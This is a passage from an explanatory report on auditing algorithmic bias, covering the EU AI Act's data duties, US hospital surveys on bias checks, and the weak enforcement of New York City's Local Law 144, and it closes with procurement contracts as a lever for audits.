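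The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes tools for hiring, emergency patient triage, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on behalf of public authorities who is eligible for health services. A private hospital's care-management score might not fall into any of these. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and under strict conditions they may process sensitive data such as race to do so.

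The Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. This is the provision described here that comes closest to the *Playbook*'s comparison of the ideal target with the label. A developer who had to write down that spending measures need would at least have to consider whether it does so equally well for everyone, but the Act doesn't specify a statistical test. Under its 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

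### What hospitals and insurers do

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% (about 29% of all hospitals) had checked for bias. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported that the second most common use was identifying high-risk patients who may need follow-up care after leaving the hospital, which is close to the purpose of the 2019 score.

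The 44% may overstate how many hospitals would have caught the problem, because a hospital that had only compared selection rates, or only checked a cost model's predictions against actual costs, could truthfully report that it had tested for bias.

KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning for purposes such as detecting fraud and deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment.

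### Whether audits change practice

The best evidence that an audit can improve a product is a joint experiment by the 2019 team and the developer, in which a new label removed 84% of the excess illness. A repair by the developer could reach every hospital that uses the product, while a hospital working alone can help only its own patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, speaking to Scientific American, praised the researchers for approaching the company because doing so can change a system already in use. The experiment showed that the repair was possible, but it is unclear whether the developer ever sold the corrected version.

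Compulsory audits have a weaker record. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective," partly because of how the department handled complaints.

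The department had trouble recognizing violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that a tool screened them are unlikely to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Better enforcement would lead more employers to publish their ratios, but an employer could still publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

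An audit is therefore most likely to change practice when someone with power over the product chooses which outcome to measure and can act on the result. Buyers often have that power. Runquist offers hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, with a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients. Obermeyer urged Medicare and Medicaid to use their market power similarly, by setting out what they will pay for and evaluating each algorithm's accuracy in independent data, overall and in protected groups. Whatever happens to disparate-impact law, a hospital could use an ordinary contract to require a vendor to name the label, supply the original scores and let the hospital compare them with its own patients' health.
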